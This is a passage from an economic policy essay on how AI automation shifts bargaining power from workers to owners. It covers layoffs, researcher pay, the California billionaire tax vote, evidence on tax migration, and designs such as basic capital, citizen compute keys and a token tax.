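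The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so the United States had about 3.7 million more jobs than in April 2023. Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, reports a Burning Glass Institute analysis suggesting that people without a degree may have their best job market in years. The evidence supports the first premise of the argument only for office workers, and mostly for the youngest of them.

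Individual companies have gone much further. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Block had more than tripled its workforce between 2019 and 2023, so some of the cuts probably reversed earlier hiring.

*The AI Layoff Trap* shows how competition could push companies to replace more workers than their owners would like. Suppose ten rivals sell in the same market. Replacing a worker saves a company 30 but removes 40 of that worker's spending, a loss the ten share equally. The company loses only 4 in sales, so it gains 26 by replacing the worker, although the ten together are 10 worse off. A basic income would support the people who lost their jobs, but in this model it would not reduce any company's reason to replace them. It would therefore not slow workers' loss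 of leverage, and the policy might need that leverage to survive.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, has a similar worry. Irwin and Brown quote his view that governments should use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services instead of relying on cash payments. He argues that a tight labour market gives workers other job offers, and so the power to ask for better pay.

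### Researchers and chip workers

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. A non-profit controlled the company, so the directors had the legal right to dismiss him. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to Altman and the colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Within five days Altman was back in charge, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

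In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the board had formal power while the staff had actual power, and the staff won without anyone stopping work. But they had a good outside option only because Microsoft owned the computers they would need and was willing to hire them. Without that option, their threat to leave would have been much weaker.

By 2025 companies were bidding for individual researchers, and Meta offered some of them more than $100 million. The New York Times reported that one of them, 24-year-old Matt Deitke, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. His yearly pay was less than a thousandth of the roughly $70 billion a year that Meta was spending on data centres and other equipment. Like the longshoremen, he cost little compared with the machinery that might stand idle or do worse without him.

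Few people had this kind of leverage, even inside AI companies. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division but spared the new lab where it had placed its most expensive recruits.

In South Korea a much larger group of workers did well. SK Hynix makes the high-bandwidth memory chips that AI processors need, and its only large competitors are Samsung and the American company Micron. In September 2025, after workers had rejected a smaller offer and prepared to strike, SK Hynix agreed to put 10% of its operating profit into bonuses, abolish a cap on them, and keep the formula for ten years. Based on forecasts at the time, the average employee would receive about 100 million won, or roughly $70,000.

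Samsung's workers went on strike in July 2024, for the first time in the company's history. Samsung said that production continued, and the strikers returned to work without an agreement. In 2026 its unions threatened another strike, this time to end a cap that limited bonuses to half of a worker's annual salary. They could now point to a rival's contract, and memory chips had become far more profitable. The workers were doing much the same jobs as in 2024, but a stoppage would have cost Samsung more.

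These workers bargained over their own pay or their own managers, and the gains went to people on the payroll. The dock agreements at least paid some of the men whom machines displaced. Highly paid chip workers and researchers pay more tax, but nothing in these disputes suggests that they would strike to protect other people's basic income.

### Agents that do the researchers' work

The researchers who won these terms are also building systems that can do much of their work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users.

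Most research consists of many such tasks in a row. An agent with a 46% chance of completing each step of a five-step project would finish the project unaided about 2% of the time. At 79% a step, it would finish 31% of the time, and at 90%, 59%. While success rates are low, someone has to find and repair the broken step, and that person is the bottleneck. When the rate is already high, a modest rise can remove most of the need for that person.

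OpenAI also found that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A company that gives a researcher that much AI to use has a lot to lose if the researcher leaves. The researcher is like the worker in the middle rows of the O-ring table, whose leverage is still rising.

METR's measurements suggest that the later rows may be reached soon. In November 2026 METR reported that the best public models could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. This task length now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with the seven months Drago and Laine relied on. If that pace held for the two years of a Congress, the tasks would become about 100 times longer, rather than 11 times. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled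 people who tried the same tasks.

These were mostly software tasks with answers that METR could check. Choosing which experiments to run is harder to score, so researchers may keep their leverage there for longer. METR also estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Researchers are therefore getting more done and becoming more valuable, while shortening the time until AI can do all of their work.

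Workers can lose bargaining power before any machine takes their job. In Gans's *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), people find work less meaningful once they know that a machine could do it. If wages adjust fully, employers have to pay more to make up for this. Otherwise, workers bear part of the loss. An AI developer can gain by showing a machine to the public before selling licences for it, because people who have seen it put a lower value on human work.

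*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their jobs if guaranteed their current salary, though a fifth would stay even if guaranteed 120% of it. Workers who thought AI was more likely to automate their jobs would leave for less, but the difference was small, at two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. Pessimism may explain it, since pessimistic people may expect both automation and poor offers. If the belief itself makes workers accept less, those who expect to be replaced would settle for a smaller basic income while they could still demand more.

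Organising could help them hold out, but in his New Republic essay Paolo Natali doubts that office workers will manage it in time. He argues that companies are eliminating their jobs before they come to see themselves as a class with shared interests. The first certified bargaining union at a major American technology company dates only from 2022. Jedlička, by contrast, expected displaced professionals to organise better than earlier workers had. So far his view fits the chip workers better than the programmers, but the chip workers already had unions.

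### One share with half the votes

As workers become replaceable, leverage passes to whoever controls the machines, and people can control a company without owning most of it. Under Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, one special share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most directors. The seven co-founders hold that share through a holding company. According to Fortune, they lose this control only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Donating most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do, would not end it.

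Everyone else shares the remaining 49.9% of the votes. Someone who bought every ordinary share would still lose any vote that the founders opposed. If a government fund bought 40% of the ordinary shares to pay its citizens a dividend, it would have only about 20% of the votes.

Anthropic's founders don't control everything, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. Its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The trust has no end date, but its terms can be amended. Its legal position is a little like that of OpenAI's board in 2023, which had the power to dismiss a chief executive but found that it could not use that power against the wishes of the staff. If AI agents could carry on the research without the staff, a walkout would no longer settle such a dispute. The outcome would depend on who had the legal right to direct the agents and the data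 centres, and on whether anyone could enforce that right.

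## 2026: votes on taxing the rich, and whether producers can leave

A government can share in the income from AI without directing any company if it can tax the owners and they can't move out of its reach. In November 2026 Californians voted on whether to tax about 250 people, some of whom control companies at the centre of the AI boom. Voters rejected the tax and, on the same ballot, made such taxes harder to pass.

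### Four taxes and a ban

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of California residents with more than $1 billion, payable in instalments over five years. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) valued those fortunes at $2.3 trillion in July 2026, about half of what the state produces in a year. Saez advised on the design of the tax and Zucman supported it, so their estimates come from one side of the dispute.

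The union SEIU United Healthcare Workers West proposed the tax to replace the $100 billion in federal health funding it expected California to lose over five years. Healthcare would have received 90% of the money. The union took the proposal directly to voters because California's legislature needs a two-thirds majority to raise taxes.

California's proposed billionaire tax lost, with 52% of votes against it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on people's financial assets. Billionaires had put the proposition on the ballot to counter the tax, according to Yu, Hwang and Kuang's *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (2026). Legislators can't override the ban, so supporters of a wealth tax would first have to persuade voters to lift it.

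Taxes on high incomes did better the same day.

| State | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California | Proposition 40: one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth | Failed, 52% against |
| California | Proposition 42: ban on new state taxes on financial assets | Passed narrowly |
| California | Proposition 3: makes higher rates on incomes above $371,000 permanent | Passed |
| Washington | 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million | Voters upheld it |
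| Colorado | Graduated income tax, reaching 8.4% above $1 million | Passed |

The taxes that won fall mainly on people like those in the scarce-worker version of the argument. An engineer in Washington with a $2 million salary will owe $99,000 under the new tax, while a founder whose shares rise by $2 billion will owe nothing on that gain until he sells some of them. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, paid no California income tax on their holdings in its parent company in 2019, 2020 or 2023, because they sold no shares and received no dividends. Of the four taxes, only Proposition 40 targeted owners' holdings, which Proposition 42 now protects.

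### Why Proposition 40 lost

The tax would have passed if about 2% of voters had switched sides. Any factor that moved that many voters could therefore have decided the result, and several explanations may be true at once.

Campaign money is the most obvious of them. The main opposing committee raised more than $333 million, and opponents outspent supporters by ten to one. Campaigns on all 14 state propositions spent nearly $1 billion, a record according to the Ceres Courier's *How the state voted on 14 propositions*. Brin alone gave more than $100 million. He and Page held almost a quarter of California's billionaire wealth, so if they held equal amounts, his tax bill would have been about $14 billion. Spending $100 million was worthwhile if it cut the chance of the tax passing by one percentage point. Acemoglu and Robinson's landowners spend money on influence for the same reason.

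Zucman told NPR's Planet Money that the money was critical in such a close contest. But Planet Money pointed out that Democrats won many races in 2026 despite huge spending against them (Speck 2026, *Why Did California's Billionaire Tax Fail to Surf the Blue Wave?*).

A second explanation is that voters feared billionaires would leave. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, warned that they would, and that the state would lose revenue. Proposition 40 ran furthest behind Democratic candidates in the counties where residents were most likely to work for a billionaire or to have seen one move to Texas or Florida. This fits a fear of exit, but people in those counties may also have had more of their own money in technology shares. The effect of the fear is hard to separate from that of campaign spending, because the advertising spread it. *Prop. 40's failure points to the tax California already pays*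 (Baig, 2026) describes the opponents' strategy as stoking economic fears and confusing voters.

Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association, which often side with Democrats, opposed the measure. They disliked how it divided the money and worried that taxpayers would leave. Speck lists an October survey in which 71% of economists and 85% of accountants opposed the tax, while 60% of tax lawyers supported it. In June the union had offered to cut the rate to 2%, but Newsom's office still called the tax fundamentally flawed.

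Support for Proposition 42 is evidence against the view that Proposition 40 failed because of its design. Someone who disliked only the details of Proposition 40 had no reason to ban every future tax on financial assets, yet by 9 November the ban had about 450,000 more yes votes than the tax (Croucher, 2026, *California's Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox*). *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes* (Walters, 2026) places the result in a long record of Californians using the ballot to reject or limit taxes. That record explains support for the ban better than it explains the vote on Proposition 3, which kept a higher tax in place.

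Better evidence could separate the three explanations:

- If money decided the vote, a poll that questioned the same people before and after the advertising should show support falling most among those who saw the most of it.
- If fear of exit decided it, voters should be keener on the same 5% tax from the federal government, which billionaires can't escape by moving to Nevada.
- If the design was the problem, support should rise when pollsters offer a random half of their sample a 2% rate or a different use for the money.

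The vote counts against the claim that a majority will tax the few, because a majority rejected a tax that would have hit roughly one Californian in 160,000. Voters in households earning under $100,000 split about evenly, and about seven in ten voters aged 65 and over opposed the tax, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). However, most of these voters had wages or pensions, and Medicaid, the main target of the federal cuts, covers only 28% of Californians. If most adults had lived on the proceeds of the tax, far more of them would have lost money by rejecting it.

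### Who left before the vote

The union had tried to stop billionaires from avoiding the tax by leaving. Proposition 40 covered those who lived in California on 1 January 2026, about five weeks after the final text appeared, so a billionaire who moved later would still have owed the tax. Roosevelt Forward's *California is putting billionaires on defense (with Emmanuel Saez)* (2026) presents the early date as a way to avoid problems that brought down wealth taxes elsewhere.

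Few people tried to beat the deadline, but they held a large part of the wealth. Fortune (2026) reported that only six prominent billionaires publicly announced they had left in time. Page reportedly spends most of his time in Florida. Brin bought a $42 million home on the Nevada side of Lake Tahoe but still works in California, and Boll and colleagues think he would have owed the tax. Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay for eight years, and made a deal with Meta to help him pay without losing his ownership stake.

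Revenue estimates depended heavily on these few people. Boll and colleagues expected $104 billion after allowing 10% for avoidance, or $89 billion if Page and three others had left successfully. Joshua Rauh and Benjamin Jaros of the Hoover Institution at Stanford expected about $30 billion, after counting nearly 30% of the tax base as already gone and allowing for the risk that courts would strike the tax down.

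Rauh and Jaros also argued that the tax would leave California $38.9 billion worse off, because the people who left would stop paying income tax there. That conclusion depends on how long they stay away. At a discount rate of 1.5%, losing $1 billion a year forever is equivalent to losing $67 billion today, while losing it for five years is equivalent to losing less than $5 billion. A state that collected $30 billion from the tax would end up about $37 billion behind if the loss were permanent and $25 billion ahead if it lasted five years.

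Boll and colleagues assume that billionaires who leave would soon return, because a one-time tax gives them no reason to stay away permanently. But billionaires might reasonably expect a second tax. The tax lawyers Noonan, Kelly and Chase (2026) thought the number of billionaires in the state could fall by half if the measure passed. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst took a position between the two sides, estimating tens of billions in revenue and possible income-tax losses of under $1 billion a year.

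California would lose less revenue if every billionaire left than it could lose in a bad year on the stock market. Billionaires paid an average of $3.2 billion a year in state income tax between 2023 and 2025, or 2.4% of what California collected from that tax. According to Croucher, the state's budget includes a warning that a sustained market fall of more than 20% could leave revenue up to $20 billion below forecast. The billionaires' companies matter more, because they employ many of the people who pay a lot of income tax.

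A backdated deadline works only once. A basic income needs money every year, and owners who expect a yearly tax have time to move.

### How often rich people move to avoid tax

Studies of American income taxes mostly find that few rich people move to avoid them. Cristobal Young, Charles Varner and two Treasury economists examined the tax returns of everyone who reported at least $1 million in income in any year from 1999 to 2011. Some moved from high-tax states to Florida, but so did people from low-tax states. With Florida excluded, tax rates seemed to have no effect on where millionaires moved, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Do High State Taxes Drive Away Millionaires?*. Young and Lurie (2022), in *Taxing the Rich*, argue that social ties keep people where they are even when they could save money by moving.

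New Jersey raised its top income tax rate to 8.97% in 2004, still below New York City's combined rate of 10.5% (Young 2026, *Millionaire Migration and the Taxation of Top Incomes*). The tax brought in about $1 billion a year, and roughly one millionaire in 2,000 moved because of it.

A larger estimate comes from California's 2012 tax rise, which voters made permanent in 2026. It added up to three percentage points to the top rates. Rauh and Shyu (2019), in *Behavioral Responses to State Income Taxation of High Earners*, used state tax records to compare departures before and after the rise. Among people earning over $5 million, the share leaving in a year rose from 1.5% to just over 2.1%. Across the whole top bracket, the extra departures removed 0.8% of the tax base, the equivalent of 535 taxpayers out of about 67,000. Varner, Young and a colleague had found negligible migration in the same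 records, so the two teams disagree about the size of the effect, but both found it to be small.

Rauh and Shyu found a much larger response among people who stayed. After the tax rose, their reported income fell sharply relative to that of similar high earners who lived elsewhere but filed California returns. Together, departures and lower reported income wiped out 45% of the expected gain in revenue within a year and 61% within two. Departures accounted for less than a tenth of that loss. Highly paid people can therefore withhold a good deal of taxable income without moving or organising a strike, though it isn't clear from the data whether they worked less or bargained less hard for pay.

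Most people with very high incomes still have a job, which ties them to colleagues and clients. Someone who lives on income from machines has fewer reasons to stay. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson, whose results Boll and colleagues use, found that a state estate tax reduces the number of the 400 richest Americans who die in that state by 35%. Younger billionaires respond less, perhaps because they are still running companies. If automation lets owners live anywhere, they may move more often than today's low rates suggest.

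Evidence on yearly wealth taxes comes from Europe and shows more movement between regions than between countries. Swiss cantons set their own rates, and *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber et al., 2022) found that cutting the rate by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43% after six years. People who moved accounted for about a quarter of that increase, or around 10% of the tax base. The effect was similar in Spain, where the number of wealthy taxpayers in Madrid rose by 7.5% relative to other regions after every region except Madrid introduced a wealth tax.

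Leaving a country is harder. Sweden unexpectedly abolished its wealth tax in 2006, and *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2025) compared people who had paid it with slightly less wealthy people who had not. The repeal cut the chance of a wealthy person leaving by 30%. But so few left in any year that each percentage point of wealth tax reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by only about 2%. Danish reforms gave similar results.

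They also followed the companies of owners who left. Employment there fell by a third, mainly because some of the companies closed, but other Swedish companies absorbed 45% of the closed ones. Across the economy, the departures caused by one extra percentage point of wealth tax reduced investment by 0.07% and employment by 0.02%, much less than critics of wealth taxes predict. However, Sweden exempted private companies in which the taxpayer held more than 25%, so many founders had little wealth tax to avoid by leaving.

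Norway raised its top wealth-tax rate to 1.1% in 2022, and the newspaper Dagens Næringsliv counted more than 30 very rich people who left that year, more than in the previous 13 years combined. Many went to Switzerland. The count doesn't show how many would have left anyway, but the government responded by tightening its exit tax. Since 2024, people who emigrate have had at most 12 years to pay tax on the gains in their shares.

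Boll and colleagues apply the Swiss response to a permanent tax on California's billionaires. If each point of tax drives away 10% of the base, revenue peaks at a rate of 10% a year, by the same reasoning as the earlier revenue curve. A yearly tax also shrinks the fortunes it falls on, which lowers the peak rate to 3.8%. On their assumptions, a 1% tax would raise about $20 billion a year at first, or roughly $500 per Californian. At the long-run peak, the tax would raise about $34 billion, or $850 each. That could fund a dividend nearly as large as Alaska's, but not a basic income.

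A national government has more power to tax people who leave. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and those who renounce citizenship owe income tax on their unrealised gains, currently at 23.8%. Most other countries tax based on residence, so their citizens can usually avoid tax by moving away.

### People, profits and data centres

The rich person's address is only one of the things that can move.

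| What moves | What the government loses | What it can still tax |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Income tax and any wealth tax | Their local property, and their company's local sales |
| A headquarters | Tax on the staff who go with it | The company's local sales and buildings |
| Profits, on paper | Tax based on where a company reports its profits | Local sales, buildings and wages |
| A planned data centre or power plant | All future tax from the site | Sales to local customers |

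Some scarce workers move readily. Studies of footballers and star inventors, which Rauh and Shyu summarise, find that when foreign stars keep 10% more of their pay in a country, about 10% more of them work there. Stars in their home country hardly respond to such changes. A country that relied on foreign engineers would find them much harder to tax than engineers who grew up there.

Moving a company's headquarters out of California saves less tax than it appears to, because the state taxes a share of the company's profits based on its sales there. If Tesla, which has its head office in Texas, made a fifth of its American sales in California, it would owe California tax on a fifth of its American profits.

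A company can move profits abroad without moving people or machines, by assigning its patents or software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and paying that subsidiary to use them. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Zucman estimated that multinationals shift 36% of the profits they make outside their home countries to tax havens. An AI company could do this easily because its most valuable asset, its trained model, is a computer file.

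A data centre can't move like that, and neither can the power plant that supplies it. The best reply to the owner version of the argument is that a machine fixed in place should be easier to tax than a skilled person who can emigrate. Boll and colleagues note that property tax is still due on a data-centre building wherever its owner lives. If automation shifts income from engineers to machines, it might make the tax base more secure.

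But much of a data centre's value wears out quickly. Suppose one costs 1,000, of which 400 pays for a building that lasts 20 years and 600 for chips that last five. It earns 250 a year after running costs, and interest is zero. Once it is running, a government could take 200 a year, and the owner would still keep it open for the remaining 50. When the chips wore out, replacing them would cost 600 and leave the owner only 250 after tax over five years, so the owner would let the site close.

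The government can take at most 130 a year if it wants the owner to keep buying chips. It can take at most 110 if it wants someone to build a new site, because the owner must also recover the cost of the building. The part that can't move therefore adds only 20 a year to what the government can collect. If a competing country charges 50, the limits fall to 70 for an existing site and 50 for a new one. More than 30 American states already offer tax breaks to attract data centres.

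A government can keep taxing a power plant more easily than chips, since the plant can run for decades without its owner replacing most of it. Chips can be shipped to another site with spare electricity. Even without moving them, a company can send customers' requests to data centres in another country and leave the taxed ones idle.

A tax on sales would avoid that problem, because the company would have to give up its customers to escape it. This protection weakens if the customers live on transfers that the tax pays for. Suppose a company sells 100 worth of services in a country and pays 100 in tax there to fund its customers' income. If it left, it would lose 100 in sales but save both the 100 in tax and the cost of providing the services.

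Owners have more reason to fight a tax politically when their machines can't be moved, as Boix argued about oil fields. Proposition 40's deadline may have had a similar effect in California. Most billionaires could no longer avoid the tax by moving, so defeating it at the ballot was the surest way to escape it. The campaign against it cost them about a third of 1% of what the tax was expected to raise.

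## 2021 to 2026: designs meant to give recipients a hold on production

Proposition 40 would have taken money from owners once and left them in control of the rest. Other proposals try to give people without wages control over something that production needs, so they could pressure owners who resisted. Trammell and Ho order the main designs by how much control citizens would get over the capital that earns the income, but leave aside how a government would raise the money.

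The proposals run in order from gifts by the rich, through a basic income and a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), to universal basic capital, which gives each citizen assets such as shares. At the far end, citizens would own machines they could personally shut down.

| Design | What citizens could withhold | Who could take it away | If the company moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
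| Philanthropy | Only their goodwill | The donor | Gifts continue if the donor wishes |
| Basic income | Their votes in elections | A legislature, often through the yearly budget | The government loses most tax on the company, except on local sales |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The fund's votes as a shareholder, if the government acts for them | Whoever controls the government | The fund keeps its shares and dividends |
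| Universal basic capital | Their own votes as shareholders | A legislature that changes the law, or a company that weakens the shares | Citizens keep their shares and dividends |
| Basic capital with off switches | The machines themselves | Anyone who can seize, bypass or hack the switches | Citizens still own their machines, if the company can't take them along |

The order is approximate. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratic state fund voting a large block of shares could influence a company more than millions of citizens with a few shares each.

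### Gifts and pledges

Philanthropy gives recipients the least control, because the donor chooses who gets the money and when it stops. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. This could do a lot of good, but the founders will choose the causes, which may not include cash for people without jobs.

Gifts are also small next to the cost of a basic income. A donated fund of $1 trillion earning 4% a year would pay each American about $118 a year. Paying each of them $10,000 a year at the same return would take a fund of about $85 trillion. In December 2025 the computer magnate Michael Dell and his wife Susan promised $250 each to 25 million American children, a total of $6.25 billion.

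### What an equal payment changes

A basic income gives everyone the same sum, so it does not narrow the gaps between their incomes. Suppose three people have incomes of 0, 20 and 100. The average is 40, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from it, is 1,867. If each person gets 30 more, they have 30, 50 and 130. The average also rises by 30, to 70, so the variance is still 1,867.

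Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka use this point in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* to argue that the effect on inequality depends on how a government funds the payment. If the government in the example takes half of everyone's income and shares the 60 it collects equally, the three people end up with 20, 30 and 70. The variance falls to 467, a quarter of what it was. The variance would also be 467 if the government burned the money, but the poorest person would then have nothing.

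The Gini coefficient, by contrast, measures income gaps relative to the average income, so it falls when everyone gets the same extra sum. The survey predicts a slight fall, but in the example the extra 30 cuts the Gini from 0.56 to 0.32.

Neither the tax nor the payment changes who owns the machines. Growiec and his co-authors point out that a 100% tax on capital income, with the revenue shared equally, would give people the same incomes as equal ownership of all capital. But under the tax, the few people who still owned the capital would have reason to hide profits, move them abroad or lobby for a lower rate.

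They could lobby for a payment that grows slowly. Suppose a basic income starts at 30% of output and the law fixes it in dollars. If output grows by 10% a year, the payment is worth 12% of output after ten years and 4% after twenty. Even a payment that grows by 8% a year falls to 21% of output after twenty years.

A payment's value also depends on what it is indexed to. A payment that follows average wages, as new American pensions do, would stagnate just when people needed it most. Suppose capital earns all of an economy's income of 1,000 and a tax takes half. A payment set at 20% of output would be 200, but one set at 20% of disposable income would be only 125, because disposable income is the 500 left after tax plus the payment itself, or 625 in total. The survey predicts that nearly all income will go to capital once machines can do every essential task, so it favours tying the payment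 to capital income.

### Shares for the state and shares for citizens

In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed combining a state fund with basic capital. Each year large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to every adult citizen. Altman estimated that within ten years each adult would get about $13,500 a year.

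Over time, the transfers would also give citizens a good deal of control. If nobody sold their shares, citizens would own 22% of each company after ten years and more than half after 28.

Shares keep their value if a company leaves the country, because a shareholder has the same claim wherever the head office is. This protects citizens if the company moves, but a hostile government in its new country could still freeze their shares. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022.

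Owners could also weaken citizens' shares without moving. Suppose citizens hold 200 of a company's 1,000 shares, and the company sells 1,000 new ones to a friendly investor. If the price is fair, the citizens' holding is worth as much as before, but their votes fall from 20% to 10%. If the price is too low, the citizens lose money as well. Founders can also give ordinary shareholders few votes from the start, as Anthropic's founders did with their special share. Trammell and Ho mention ownership structures in which minority shareholders can veto certain changes. A veto over new shares and voting rules would protect citizens, though it could slow companies' fundraising.

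*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* warns that basic capital would stop reducing inequality if people could sell it or accumulate other people's holdings. If 5% of the remaining holders sold each year, 36% would still have their shares after twenty years. Starting in 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply for cash or put them into funds that collapsed, and a small group ended up owning much of Russian industry.

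Trammell and Ho consider why a state should not just pay cash and let people buy shares. Two of their answers are that some people would save too little and that concentrated ownership harms everyone. Someone who sells a voting share gets the full price but bears only a tiny part of the harm if a billionaire ends up controlling the company, so each person might sensibly sell even if all would regret the result.

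A ban on selling shares would leave recipients with no income from companies that pay no dividends, and many technology companies have gone years without paying one. The law would have to require companies to pay out part of their profits. The ban would also remove one advantage Meade saw in property, that a person can live on savings during a dispute. The economist John Roemer suggested a partial solution in 1994. Citizens would hold their shares through coupons that they could exchange for other shares but not for money, so they could still give up their shares in a badly run company.

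A state fund avoids some of these problems because it can keep its shares and vote them together. American small investors usually vote only about three in ten of their shares. But a fund large enough to control companies would give officials power over technology, jobs and the source of everyone's income. Officials can also steal from such a fund. American prosecutors allege that people connected to 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund, took more than $4.5 billion.

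Norway limits the danger by investing its oil fund only abroad and capping its stake in any listed company at 10% of the votes. These rules make it hard for a Norwegian government to run companies through the fund, but also for Norwegians to use the fund as leverage. A country that wanted leverage would have to accept more of the danger.

### Machines that citizens could switch off

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a government could later withhold any wealth it distributes. They propose distributing power as well, by giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's computing capacity that only that citizen could activate or lease to someone else. Citizens could then withhold computing capacity as workers withhold labour.

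The earlier bargaining model gives a rough value for the keys. Recipients get nothing if owners can produce the whole 1,000 without anyone's consent. Suppose instead that output depends on computing alone and citizens hold keys to 30% of the computing power, so owners can produce only 700 without them. If citizens can't use their share without the owners' software, the two sides split the remaining 300 evenly and citizens get 150. Citizens would get the full 300 if they could earn that much by leasing to a rival.

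Citizens would have to act together to get these terms. If a tenth of them withheld their computing, output would fall by only 3%, and those people would lose their lease income during the dispute. A basic income could support them, much as Wright hoped it would support strikers.

The keys would also lose value as the economy grew. If companies quadrupled the country's computing power without issuing new keys, citizens' share would fall from 30% to 7.5%. Because of this, and because the original chips would wear out within several years, the right would have to cover a fixed share of every new generation of chips. Altman suggested something similar in 2024, when he wondered whether people might get "universal basic compute", a slice of a future model's computing power to use, sell or donate. But if the company controlled that slice, citizens would have only its promise to provide it.

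Trammell and Ho describe a more drastic version, in which each citizen owns valuable equipment and can shut it down or even destroy it. They accept that this could be immensely risky if done badly, and they offer it mainly to show what complete control would mean.

The worst risk is that many switches would fail together, because millions of them would probably run on the same software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A hacker or a hostile country that found a flaw in the switches could do far more damage. Criminals could also force people to hand over their keys.

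Threatening to pause a machine is safer and more believable than threatening to destroy it, because the owner can restart it after a settlement. But companies would respond by moving their essential work to machines that nobody else could stop, much as the British government stockpiled coal before the miners' strike. The pause switches would give citizens lasting leverage only if the law covered enough of the machines companies could not do without.

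### Measures for the years before full automation

Some proposals would take effect while people still have jobs. Growiec and his co-authors discuss a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which countries would agree to cap the production of robots and computing power. Governments would auction permits to build them and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". The permit charge would be harder to avoid than a tax on profits, because companies would have to pay it before they built anything.

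Because chips wear out, owners would need new permits every few years just to keep their capacity. A government that answered to recipients could also refuse to sell them, provided that other countries kept to the cap.

A tax on AI use would need less agreement between countries. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies usually bill by the token. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) call for research on a tax added to that bill. At a 10% rate, a company that billed $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the customer's country, so moving its data centre or head office would not reduce the tax.

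Companies would have reason to under-report the number of tokens. The cloud firms that run the models could check the count against their own records. If that failed, the tax office could charge a standard rate for each type of model, as Norway has done with oil, or send auditors to inspect the model. Irwin and colleagues say only full inspection would work at present. Businesses could also avoid the tax by running free models on their own computers. The United States might retaliate against countries that adopted the tax, as it threatened to over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest a group of countries could adopt it together.

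The proposed token tax would exempt AI that businesses buy to produce something else, to avoid discouraging investment. The tax would therefore not apply to a company that replaced its accounts department with AI agents. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* ranks the token tax as the least effective of the policies it covers in the long run. The paper predicts that AI software will become abundant, so income will go instead to the owners of scarce chips and robots.

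Hertel-Fernandez would strengthen the organisations that workers already have. Under his plan, workers could choose between a state unemployment fund and one run by a certified union or similar organisation. Their payroll contributions would go to the fund they chose, and federal subsidies would supplement them. The union fund would pay benefits, arrange retraining and help people find jobs. In a poll by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against it.

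Sweden has long had union-linked unemployment funds and high union membership. In 2007 a new government raised the funds' membership fees, and the share of employees in unions fell from 77% in 2006 to 71% in 2008. This suggests that the funds help unions keep members, and that a hostile government can quickly weaken that effect. The funds could help workers bargain during the transition to full automation, but after it there would be few wages to fund them and unions could not threaten to strike.

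### Winning guarantees early

People can demand more while employers and governments still need their work. The blogger philosophybear warns that a basic income won't necessarily follow a fall in the demand for labour, and urges people to get guarantees upfront. Irwin and colleagues want legislatures to pass a token tax before governments lose their reason to look after citizens.

Part of that reason is money. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula from Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP:

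(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is capital's share of income, and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If *ε* is 0.5, taxes on labour can raise up to 46% of GDP when capital gets 40% of income, but less than 10% when capital gets 90%.

Irwin and colleagues overstate the evidence that governments then abandon their citizens. They write that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong, as the Gulf's long record of generous transfers shows.

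The main objection to the timing claim is that a later government can repeal what an earlier one passed. If recipients need leverage to keep a payment, winning it early might only postpone its end. Acemoglu and Robinson described this commitment problem. An early start helps most if repeal is difficult, and some designs are much harder to repeal than others.

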